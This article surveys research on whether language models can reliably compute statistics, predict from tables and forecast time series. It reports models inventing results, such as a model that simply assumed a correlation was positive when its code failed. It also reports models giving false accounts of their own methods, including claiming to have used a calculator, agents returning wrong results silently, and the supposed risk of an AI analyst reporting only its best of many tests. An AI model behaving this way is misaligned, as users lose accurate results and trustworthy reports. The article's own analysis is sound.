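# Can large language models be trusted to find statistical patterns in data?

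## What statistical analysis guarantees, and three ways a language model can do it

Statistical analysis means drawing conclusions from data, usually from a sample, about something larger than the sample. For example, a hospital might compare two hundred patients to learn how well a treatment works in general. The established procedures for doing this, called classical methods, include regression, which fits an equation relating an outcome to other variables, and hypothesis tests, which measure how easily chance in the sample could produce an apparent effect. When the assumptions of these methods hold, we can work out mathematically how often they will lead to wrong conclusions.

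Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do much of the same work. A user can paste in a table or upload a file and ask what patterns it contains. No theorem gives the error rate of the answer, so one has to measure it for a particular model on a particular kind of data and compare it with a classical method's.

### What a test guarantees

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, for example that a treatment makes no difference or that two columns of a table are unrelated. The analyst calculates how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts and converts that distance into a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

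The analyst chooses the test's false positive rate by setting the cut-off. If there is no effect and the cut-off is 5%, the test will still report an effect in 5% of studies over the long run, and a cut-off of 1% lowers this to 1%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the cut-off is part of the study's design, so the analyst has to fix it in advance, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data.

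The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of datasets with a real pattern in which the test reports the pattern. It is harder to control because it depends on the size of the effect and the number of observations. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two trials that both observe a difference of 3 between treated and untreated patients. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is 2 in trial A and 1 in trial B. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, so the difference is significant only in trial B. Halving a standard error takes roughly four times as many patients. If the true difference is 3, a test at the 5% cut-off will detect it in about 85% of trials like B but only 32% of trials like A. A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. Conversely, in a very large dataset, even a trivial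 effect can produce a tiny p-value.

The chance that a significant finding is wrong can be much higher than 5%, as *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) shows. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. With a detection rate of 80%, it finds 80 of those. Of the 900 useless drugs, 5% also pass, which adds 45. So 45 of the 125 significant results are false, or 36%. If none of the drugs had worked, every significant result would have been false. Searching a dataset for whatever patterns it may hold is similar to testing these drugs, and the less plausible the candidate patterns are, the larger the share of significant results that will be false. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that even people with advanced statistical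 training make mistakes like reading the 5% as the chance that a significant finding is wrong.

### The conditions on the guarantee

The error rates hold only if the test's assumptions hold. Some assumptions concern the data, for example that patients entered the treatment group at random, or that those who dropped out did so at random. Others concern the analyst, such as the assumption that nobody picked this analysis because of its result. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions at once, including this one. A very small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false or that one of the other assumptions is, and a reader can't determine which from the p-value alone.

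The assumption about picking is the easiest to break. An analyst has to choose which variables to use, which cases to exclude, what to control for, and which model and test to apply. One full set of these choices is called a specification. Trying several specifications and reporting the one that gives the wanted or significant result is p-hacking. Wasserstein and Lazar write in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association approved in 2016, that this practice leaves the reported p-values "essentially uninterpretable". According to the statement, the same problem arises when an analyst runs no extra tests but decides what to present after looking at the results, without telling the reader. The statement therefore calls on researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran.

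The damage is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, imagine comparing twenty genes between patients and healthy people when none of the genes has anything to do with the disease. Each test has a 0.95 chance of avoiding a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

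1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So an analyst who runs twenty tests on pure noise has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result, although each test has only a 5% chance of a false positive. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. *Multiple statistical tests* (Madan, 2016) compares it to throwing a twenty-sided die. Any given number has a one in twenty chance of coming up on each throw, and by the same formula it has a 40% chance of coming up at least once in ten throws and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. Madan adds that the formula overstates the problem when the tests overlap, as when someone measures nearly the same thing in several ways.

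Twenty tests is not many. A table with twenty unrelated columns contains 190 pairs, and on average nine or ten of them will pass the 5% cut-off. Statistical corrections can tighten the cut-off as the number of tests grows, but the analyst has to know how many tests were run to apply one.

### Correlations that mislead

A spurious correlation is an association that does not come from the relationship someone claims it shows. It can arise by chance, as when a gene happens to differ between patients and healthy people. It can also come from a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because older children have both bigger feet and more years of reading practice.

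Errors in the data can also produce false patterns. Suppose a survey office enters 999 for every skipped question, and some people skip the questions on both age and weekly working hours. Their rows have 999 in both columns, far above everyone else's values, so a program that treats 999 as a real answer will report a strong correlation between age and hours.

A classical test at a 5% cut-off limits only the errors due to chance. Repeating the gene study on new patients would probably show that the gene's association was due to chance. The link between foot size and reading would appear in every new sample, with smaller p-values as the samples grew. So would the link between age and working hours, until someone checked the raw rows. Protecting against confounding and bad data requires knowing how the data arose. In principle, a language model might help with this, since it was trained on a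 lot of text about what survey codes usually mean and how children grow.

### What hallucination means for data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits, and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers first train it to predict the tokens in an enormous body of text, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring rewards guessing, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

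The result is usually called hallucination, which *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for software built on language models, defines as fluent output that the input, the retrieved context or the world does not support. A model can hallucinate even when the prompt contains everything it needs to answer correctly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though there is only one. The letters were in the prompt, much as the numbers are when someone pastes in a table.

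For data analysis, *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark of conversational data analysis, gives the example of a trend or numeric result that is not present in the data. Such errors can be divided into three kinds, which need different checks. A model may invent a value, such as a sales figure for March when the file stops in February, which a reader can catch by looking at the file. It may invent a calculation, such as a correlation of 0.42 that was never computed, which a reader can catch by redoing the calculation. Both of these are fabrication. Third, a model may draw a conclusion that its results don't support. For example, it correctly computes a correlation, obtains a p-value of 0.20, and writes that advertising raises sales. Since every number is correct, only a reader who knows what the numbers can support will notice the error.

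In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models questions about scientific data and labelled the first mistake in each wrong answer. On questions that required inference from a sample to something wider, the models drew a conclusion that their analysis did not support in about 10% of the cases where this could occur, typically because they misjudged significance. On exploratory questions, they often mistook noise for signal. Stronger models picked the wrong variables less often than weaker ones, but they still chose unsuitable methods and misdescribed how variables were related, which are harder errors for an outsider to notice.

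### Three ways of using a model

In direct reading, the user puts the numbers in the prompt and the model answers without running code, doing any arithmetic in the text it generates. *LYNX* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of this kind as hard to scale to large datasets and more prone to factual and arithmetic errors than those that pass the work to a database or an interpreter. All the forms of hallucination are possible. There is also no cut-off that the user could set to 5% to control the false positive rate, so when the model reports a trend, that rate is unknown unless someone measures it in a separate experiment.

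Another way to use a model is to ask it for a statistic without supplying the data, so it can draw only on its training. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), which tested models on 35 questions about American census microdata, included such a condition mainly to check whether the answers had leaked into the training text. Without the data, the models made large errors.

A user can instead ask the model to write analysis code and then run it themselves. The computer does the arithmetic, so the output is a real result of whatever the code did. Some mistakes are easy to notice. If the model invents a column name, for example, the program stops with an error message. Code that runs but answers a slightly different question is more dangerous. It might drop cases it should have kept, or apply a test whose assumptions the data violate. The user has to catch these mistakes, but a user who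 asked for help because they could not write the code may not be able to judge it either. The user can also p-hack without meaning to, by asking for one revision after another and stopping when the result looks right.

An AI analyst is a language model that writes and runs analysis code in a loop, using the output to decide what to do next, and finally reports a conclusion. The main change is who checks the steps. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scale used for self-driving cars, which runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where people have no part. A model that only drafts code is at level 1, and the person is still responsible for using and verifying its output. At level 2 the system runs code and reacts to the results within a procedure that a person laid out, and at level 3 it plans the procedure itself while a person supervises.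 AI analysts are at levels 2 and 3, where the person may see little more than the final report.

Language models make different mistakes when they run code than when they read the data directly. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) gave two openly downloadable models multiple-choice questions about series of measurements over time, and had a language model label the faults in each answer. When the models read the data directly, 33% of answers used an approach unsuited to the question, compared with 10% when they ran code. But the share that used a suitable approach with the wrong specific method or threshold rose from 7% to 24%. The labels are approximate, since two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled a sample by hand, but differences this large are unlikely to be an artefact of the labelling. Invented values were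 close to 0% in every set-up, which may be mainly because the answer to a multiple-choice question is seldom a number. In one case, the code kept failing with syntax errors, and the model wrote that it would simply assume the correlation was positive.

Most failures of AI analysts are harder to notice than that. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR had scored zero. In 405 of them, or 70%, the agent had returned a wrong result with no sign of trouble. The causes included selecting the wrong data, making errors in transformation or calculation, giving the wrong output, and using fabricated or unsupported data. One task called for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined the tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the program paired every row in one with every row in the other and returned a normal-looking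 table of 25 rows instead of five.

The loop also brings back the problem of multiple comparisons, in an easily missed form. An AI analyst can try dozens of specifications in a few minutes and report only one. If the report leaves out the others, its p-value may be calculated correctly and still carry no guarantee, and readers can't correct it because they don't know how many tests were run. Researchers can expose the problem with null data, which they simulate or shuffle so that no relation of the kind being tested remains. Any pattern the analyst reports in that data is a false positive.

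## What happens when a model reads numbers without running code

Suppose a user pastes in a table of 1,000 shops, with columns for advertising spending and sales, and asks how strongly the two are correlated. Without running code, the model has no calculator, so it has to do any arithmetic inside the network that predicts the next token or in the text it writes before its answer.

### From digits to tokens

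First, a program called a tokeniser splits the table into tokens. Different models split numbers differently, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?*, a study of multiplication errors. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number of up to three digits, whereas Qwen and Gemma models use a separate token for every digit. A sales figure of 48273 becomes two tokens in Llama 3, 482 and 73, and five in Qwen. The token 482 stands for 48,200 in this figure but for 482,000 in 482106, so the model has to work out each token's value from the neighbouring tokens.

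The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through dozens of layers that adjust it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined these vectors in three openly downloadable models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They could approximate the vector for a whole number *a* by combining *a* itself with four pairs of values:

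cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The part that grows with *a* gives the number's rough size. Each pair places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T steps. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. On the circle with T = 2, the position shows whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix, because a line and a circle together make one. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes similar periodic patterns in different language models, and finds that when a model learns addition from scratch, the tokeniser determines whether the pattern appears.

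### How a model adds

The three models add by turning the clock hands. For 7 + 5, the hand on the ten-step circle starts at 7, moves on by five and lands on 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, the middle layers combine the two helices at the equals sign into the helix of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. To check that the model uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark deleted the helix from the vectors, which did about as much damage as deleting the vectors entirely. The method isn't exact. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1-8B was right 98% of the time, GPT-J 81% and Pythia 77%.

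In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report a related division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised addition table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gives 95. This account is partial, since the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

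The same addition table is active when Claude reads columns of figures. In one table of astronomical observations, earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted, without being asked to add, that it would end at minute 45. Training on text with many tables has taught the model to produce a number that fits. This helps when the task is to predict a value, but it also means that an invented entry can look right.

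With longer numbers, models are more likely to make mistakes in carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. In a shorter sum, such as 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. The correct carry is the whole part, 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model represents something like the continuous value 1.51, with some noise, and then rounds it down. A little noise doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can raise the carry to 2 and make the hundreds digit one too high, an error that is very hard to spot in a ten-digit total.

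Errors in multiplication can be just as hard to notice. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit by four-digit numbers, and didn't let them write out intermediate steps. The models got between 25% and 61% right. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average, so a reader who checks only that an answer is about the right size would accept most of its mistakes.

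Larger models do much better, but they also make mistakes when they have to give only the answer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other leading 2025 models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made noticeable errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually did. Few real tables contain 20-digit numbers, so for data analysis it matters more how many operations a model can carry out correctly.

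### What a correlation requires

The usual measure of how closely two columns move together is Pearson's correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two values in row *i*, x̄ and ȳ are the column means, and Σ means the sum over all rows. A row adds a positive amount to the top line when both its values are above average or both are below.

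For 1,000 rows, the two means take 1,998 additions and 2 divisions, and the differences from the means take 2,000 subtractions. Then there are 3,000 products, 1,000 for the top line and 1,000 squares for each column. Summing them takes 2,997 additions, and a final product, square root and division give *r*. That makes 10,000 operations. If each of the 3,000 products were right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be:

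0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This is an illustration, not a measured error rate. Real errors are not independent, and a small mistake in one product out of 3,000 would hardly move *r*. But the same formula shows how much depends on the accuracy of each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find how many steps a model can complete without a mistake with probability *s*, when each step is right with probability *p*:

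H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model's accuracy stays at 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy did not stay constant. When they planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, models that answered directly made more mistakes later, but models trained to reason in writing first did not. An ordinary statistics program performs 10,000 operations in a fraction of a second and keeps about sixteen significant digits throughout.

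### What written working changes

A model that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers in which to compute the answer (36 in Qwen3-4B). It can process many rows in parallel, but any sequence of operations that each depend on the previous result has to fit within those layers. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, because each subtotal becomes part of the input for the next step.

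Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to measure how much written working helps. The prompt listed words with two-digit values, and the model had to look up one word after another and add the values. Without written working, none of the models they tested this way, including the very large DeepSeek-V3, could handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

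Models released since then can probably complete more steps, but a correlation over 1,000 rows takes nearly five times as many operations as the number of steps GPT-5 completed, and many of those operations are harder than adding a two-digit number. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), leading models were almost perfect at addition and sorting but needed very long written reasoning for multiplication, division and standard deviations. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, graded statistical tasks by whether open models of up to 70 billion parameters could do them without a tool. The mean of three to five numbers was easy, and the standard deviation of eight to fifteen was borderline. They classed a correlation over 20 to 30 pairs as hard, meaning that models almost never succeed without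 a tool.

The length of a model's written working is a rough check on whether it did the calculation. Even at ten tokens per operation, writing out the correlation over 1,000 rows would take 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. A model that replies after a paragraph or two hasn't worked through the formula in writing.

### Results without a calculation

Such a model may still output an *r* of 0.62. The figure may come from the column headings, since advertising and sales usually rise together and the training data contains many statements to that effect. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) deliberately uses this by prompting a model for the correlation between two columns given only their names and descriptions. Such guesses are unstable. In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions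 across populations* (2026), researchers asked a model for the same correlations fifty times each, and the answers typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. For air pollution and lung capacity, the answers clustered around two values, one positive and one negative.

A guess based on the column headings will be close when the data contain the expected relation and furthest off when the data contradict it, which is when the user most needs the calculation.

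A plausible p-value is even easier to produce, because it depends only on *r* and the number of rows. With 1,000 rows, any correlation stronger than about 0.1 in either direction has a p-value below 0.001, so a model can write "p < 0.001" and often be right without calculating anything. With 30 rows, a correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.11 and one of 0.4 about 0.03, so an error of 0.1 in *r* can change whether the result counts as significant.

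A model's explanation of how it got a figure may not describe what it actually did. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, although they had traced the answer to the two parallel pathways. They explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the same research, describes a harder problem on which the model's written reasoning mentioned using a calculator, when the model had guessed incorrectly. A model's claim to have computed a correlation "across all 1,000 rows" is therefore weak evidence that it did so.

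A calculator helps only if the model uses it. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which tasks each model would fail without a tool, using the model's internal vectors from before it began its answer. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when the prompt described tools as expensive, most of the models also skipped them on hard tasks that called for them, and lost accuracy.

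In the extreme case, a model has neither code nor data. Dotter and Shao tested this in the recall condition of their census study for the research organisation Mathematica. Some tasks were about causes, and others required population estimates, in which each row is weighted by the number of residents it represents. Without code or data, the models often made errors large enough to change the conclusion a decision-maker would draw. Even ChatGPT 5.1, which got every causal task right when it could run code, had much higher error rates without it.

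### How error grows with the table

In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) tested how well models read numbers given in the prompt. They included tables of different sizes and asked questions such as how strongly departure and arrival delays correlate among certain flights. The models could explain their reasoning before answering. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, performed best overall.

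| Table size (tokens) | Look up a value | Average | Sum | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42% | 48% | 55% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 40% | 38% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 69% | 33% | 36% | 24% |
| 6,000 | 69% | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| 8,000 | 64% | 15% | 15% | 11% |

*Share of correct answers by GPT-4o-mini, from Wolff and Hulsebos.*

Apart from an odd low score on the smallest tables, the model's ability to find a single value barely changed as the tables grew, but its averages, sums and correlations became much less accurate. So it could usually still find the numbers in a larger table, but it couldn't reliably combine them. Accuracy fell further for four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5, for example, got 57% of sums right on the smallest tables and under 2% on the largest, which were 8,000 tokens long, or perhaps a few hundred rows.

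Earlier tests made models look better because they offered multiple-choice answers, which someone pasting in a table doesn't have. On the largest tables, Qwen2.5 scored about 30 percentage points higher on averages and 60 points higher on subtraction when the right answer was among the options.

More precise data may not help either. The position paper *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other models of that period could recognise correlations in raw numbers. Extra decimal places improved the results of classical algorithms but not those of the language models.

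Models also become less accurate with more data on a related task, reading social media posts and reporting numerical totals. In *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026), most models did best with 10 to 50 posts. Beyond 500 posts, numerical errors increased for every type of model, and even the most capable ones became less accurate as the number of posts approached 1,000.

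## Predicting from tables and time series: language models against statistical models

A language model that can't calculate a correlation from a table may still be able to predict a missing value in it. A prediction only has to be close to the truth, and a model can get close by continuing a pattern in the rows, copying the value from a similar row, or using information about the subject from its training text.

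### Regression in the prompt

Suppose five shops spent 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 thousand pounds on advertising and had sales of 5.1, 6.8, 9.2, 10.9 and 13.0 thousand. A sixth shop plans to spend 6. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is:

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 19.9 / 10 = 1.99

The line passes through the two means, 3 and 9, so it starts at 9 − 1.99 × 3 = 3.03. The prediction for the sixth shop is 3.03 + 1.99 × 6 = 14.97.

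To get a prediction from a language model, the user writes the five pairs as text, adds "advertising 6, sales" and lets the model continue. This is called in-context learning because the model uses examples in the prompt while its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. An answer of 15 would be very good. A model that copied the nearest shop's sales would answer 13.

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can in principle do something like least squares, because its attention mechanism computes weighted sums over earlier positions in the prompt and least squares is built from sums over the rows of data. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) trained a small transformer on 5,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 50 noisy points around its own line, and the network had to output the least-squares prediction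 for a 51st. A chatbot is trained to predict text instead, so how close it comes to least squares has to be tested.

In an early experiment with impressive results, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (*From Words to Numbers*, 2024) gave twelve language models 50 examples computed from a formula and asked them to predict the next output. When the formula was linear and only one of three input variables mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression. Two methods that combine many decision trees did much worse, with errors of 2.58 for gradient boosting and 5.32 for random forest.

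But these data suited the language models. The data contained no noise apart from the rounding of the inputs, so the models had an exact pattern to continue. The tree methods were at a disadvantage because a decision tree splits rows with yes-or-no questions and can only approximate a straight line with a series of steps. When the data came from a randomly generated neural network instead, the language models did poorly.

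### Noise, more rows and more columns

Noise alone doesn't prevent language models from predicting well. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3 models on noisy curves with one to four inputs. As the number of examples rose towards 49, the models' error approached that of a classical method set up for the kind of curve being tested, and it was well below the error from copying the nearest example.

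With ten inputs, the results were much worse. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, simulated a linear relation with a little noise. Linear regression had an average error of 0.079, which is about what the noise alone produces. GPT-4o-mini had an error of 0.92 with 10 examples and 0.93 with either 20 or 500. Predicting the overall average every time gave an error of 1.53. The regression had 4,000 rows, but by the standard formula for its prediction error, 20 rows would be enough to bring the error down to about 0.12.

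The model's answers also depended on the variable names and the order of the examples, which should make no difference. Neither affects a least-squares fit. Changing the names from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed the model's error by 26% to 29% in this setting and by 82% in another. Reversing the order of the examples changed it by up to 34%. A second model, Llama 3, gave more attention to the first and last examples than to those in the middle, which may be part of the explanation.

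Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, which is a small model from 2024. They gave it no tools and compared it with eight classical classifiers at sorting rows into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. It did poorly, and several popular explanations for this turned out to be wrong. Rounding the numbers didn't help, and neither did asking for fewer predictions at a time. The model could also read the columns, since it nearly always found and copied the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it.

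Claude's performance depended on how many columns it had to combine. Garnelo and Czarnecki multiplied each table by a random matrix, which mixes the original columns into a chosen number of new ones. As the number of new columns grew, the classical methods stayed level or improved, and only Claude got worse. With about 16 columns or more, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class. The same happened when they took points described by two numbers and spread the same information over as many as 64 columns. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) had already reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled as the number of columns grew. Garnelo's employer makes a competing kind of model for tables, so replications would be useful, and the experiment is simple enough to repeat.

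Giving the model only the most relevant rows can make the task easier. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, picked the eight most similar rows for each prediction and showed them to four open models. They compared the models with a vote among the same rows, in which closer rows counted for more. Across 19 datasets, the vote was right 85.5% of the time and the best language model, Gemma3-27B, was right 85.3% of the time, a difference too small to show which is better. The other three models scored two to four points below the vote. Gemma beat the vote by 3.6 points when only four of the eight rows shared the most common label. Otherwise, most of the accuracy came from using a classical distance formula to choose the rows.

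### Models pretrained on tables

A third kind of predictor, besides chatbots and classical methods, is the tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained to predict from tables. The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. It is trained on simulated data. A program creates a rule that connects some columns to an outcome, generates rows from it, and gives the network some rows with their outcomes and others without. The network predicts the missing outcomes, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. After repeating this on enough datasets, each with a new rule, the network has learned a general procedure for predicting from rows.

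A user then supplies a real table and the new rows, and the network makes its predictions in one pass, without fitting anything to that table. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the September 2026 version, the first release could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the current one handles a million rows and 6,000 columns.

The usual comparison is with boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which add small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. TabArena, a common benchmark, has 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows, chosen from 1,053 candidates (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The best version of TabPFN-3.5, a foundation model, ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena. It beat the strongest method that isn't a foundation model, a neural network called RealMLP, in 96% of comparisons. These are the maker's own figures, but the maker also acknowledges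 that tuned neural networks still do best on very large tables, on predictions for later dates, and on groups missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital.

Independent comparisons of the previous version, TabPFN-3, are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), it beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759), while TabPFN-3 did better on small diabetes and heart-disease tables. For an important prediction task, it therefore makes sense to try both TabPFN and a boosted-tree model such as CatBoost or XGBoost.

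These results are not evidence about chatbots, even though TabPFN is also a transformer. TabPFN takes in each number as a quantity, along with its rank in its column, whereas a chatbot receives tokens made of digits. TabPFN was trained entirely to predict outcomes from rows, while a chatbot is trained mainly to predict text. So even if a headline that "AI beats boosted trees" is true of TabPFN, it may be false of a chatbot. Unlike TabPFN, though, a chatbot can use a column heading like "cholesterol".

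### When column names help

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much column names help language models make predictions. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, up to 100 example rows from each of 20 scientific datasets and asked for one numerical prediction at a time. They compared these models with TabPFN, XGBoost and random forest, which received the same rows. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome, and negative for worse ones.

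| Example rows | Language models, with column names | TabPFN and tree methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

*Median R² across 20 datasets, from Ma and colleagues.*

The language models had a large advantage with five rows, but it had almost disappeared by 100. The names alone were not enough, with a median R² of −0.34 when the models saw no rows. Without the names, the language models performed similarly to the other methods at five or ten rows, but TabPFN was ahead from 25 rows on. The results also held on six datasets published after the models' training ended, so memorised datasets can't fully explain them.

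The names have to match the columns to help much. With five rows, correct names raised R² by 0.34 over no names. When Ma and colleagues attached the same names to the wrong columns, the gain fell to 0.05, and names from an unrelated subject made predictions slightly worse. An analyst whose columns are called V1 to V30, or whose export has shifted the headings by one, shouldn't expect this benefit.

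At 100 rows, removing the names lowered performance by only 0.04, on tables with up to 30 columns. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Garnelo and Czarnecki found at about 16 columns. The two studies used different models, tables and tasks, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflict. A large number of columns is a reason to check a model's predictions against a regression, but there doesn't seem to be a fixed number at which models fail.

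Reasoning models add to the uncertainty. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025), most language models did worse than linear regression on small tables of numbers. But on a table about servo motors, one version of GPT-5 reached an R² of 0.89, against 0.64 for the regression. A linear model may have been wrong for those data, so a fair comparison also includes decision-tree models.

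### Forecasting time series

In 2023, Gruver and colleagues introduced LLMTime, which writes the past values of a time series, such as monthly sales, as a string of digits and has an ordinary language model continue it. Other researchers built pretrained language models into larger forecasting networks. In 2024, Tan and colleagues removed or replaced the language model in three of these networks. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews this test and finds little evidence that the language models contributed to the calculation.

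Dedicated forecasting models, the time-series equivalent of TabPFN, learn from large collections of series and usually from no text. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. Training on text can even reduce accuracy. *Chronicle* (2026), a model of both language and time series, forecast slightly less accurately after a training stage that mixed the two.

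*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with recent chatbots on 10,000 stretches of real data, including electricity use, traffic and sales. Lower scores are better, and the baseline, the seasonal naive forecast, has a score of 1. This forecast repeats the last cycle, so the forecast for next December is last December's value.

| Method | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
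|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Forecast error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, by length of forecast, from Liu and colleagues.*

When given only past values, both chatbots did worse on medium and long forecasts than a method that simply repeats the last cycle. Dedicated forecasting models did better than the chatbots, and the choice of data can't explain this, because Liu and colleagues kept only stretches that such models had found difficult. Some of the chatbots' error came from producing the wrong number of values. Claude produced the requested number in about 2% of medium forecasts and 1% of long ones, and the researchers had to cut or pad the rest.

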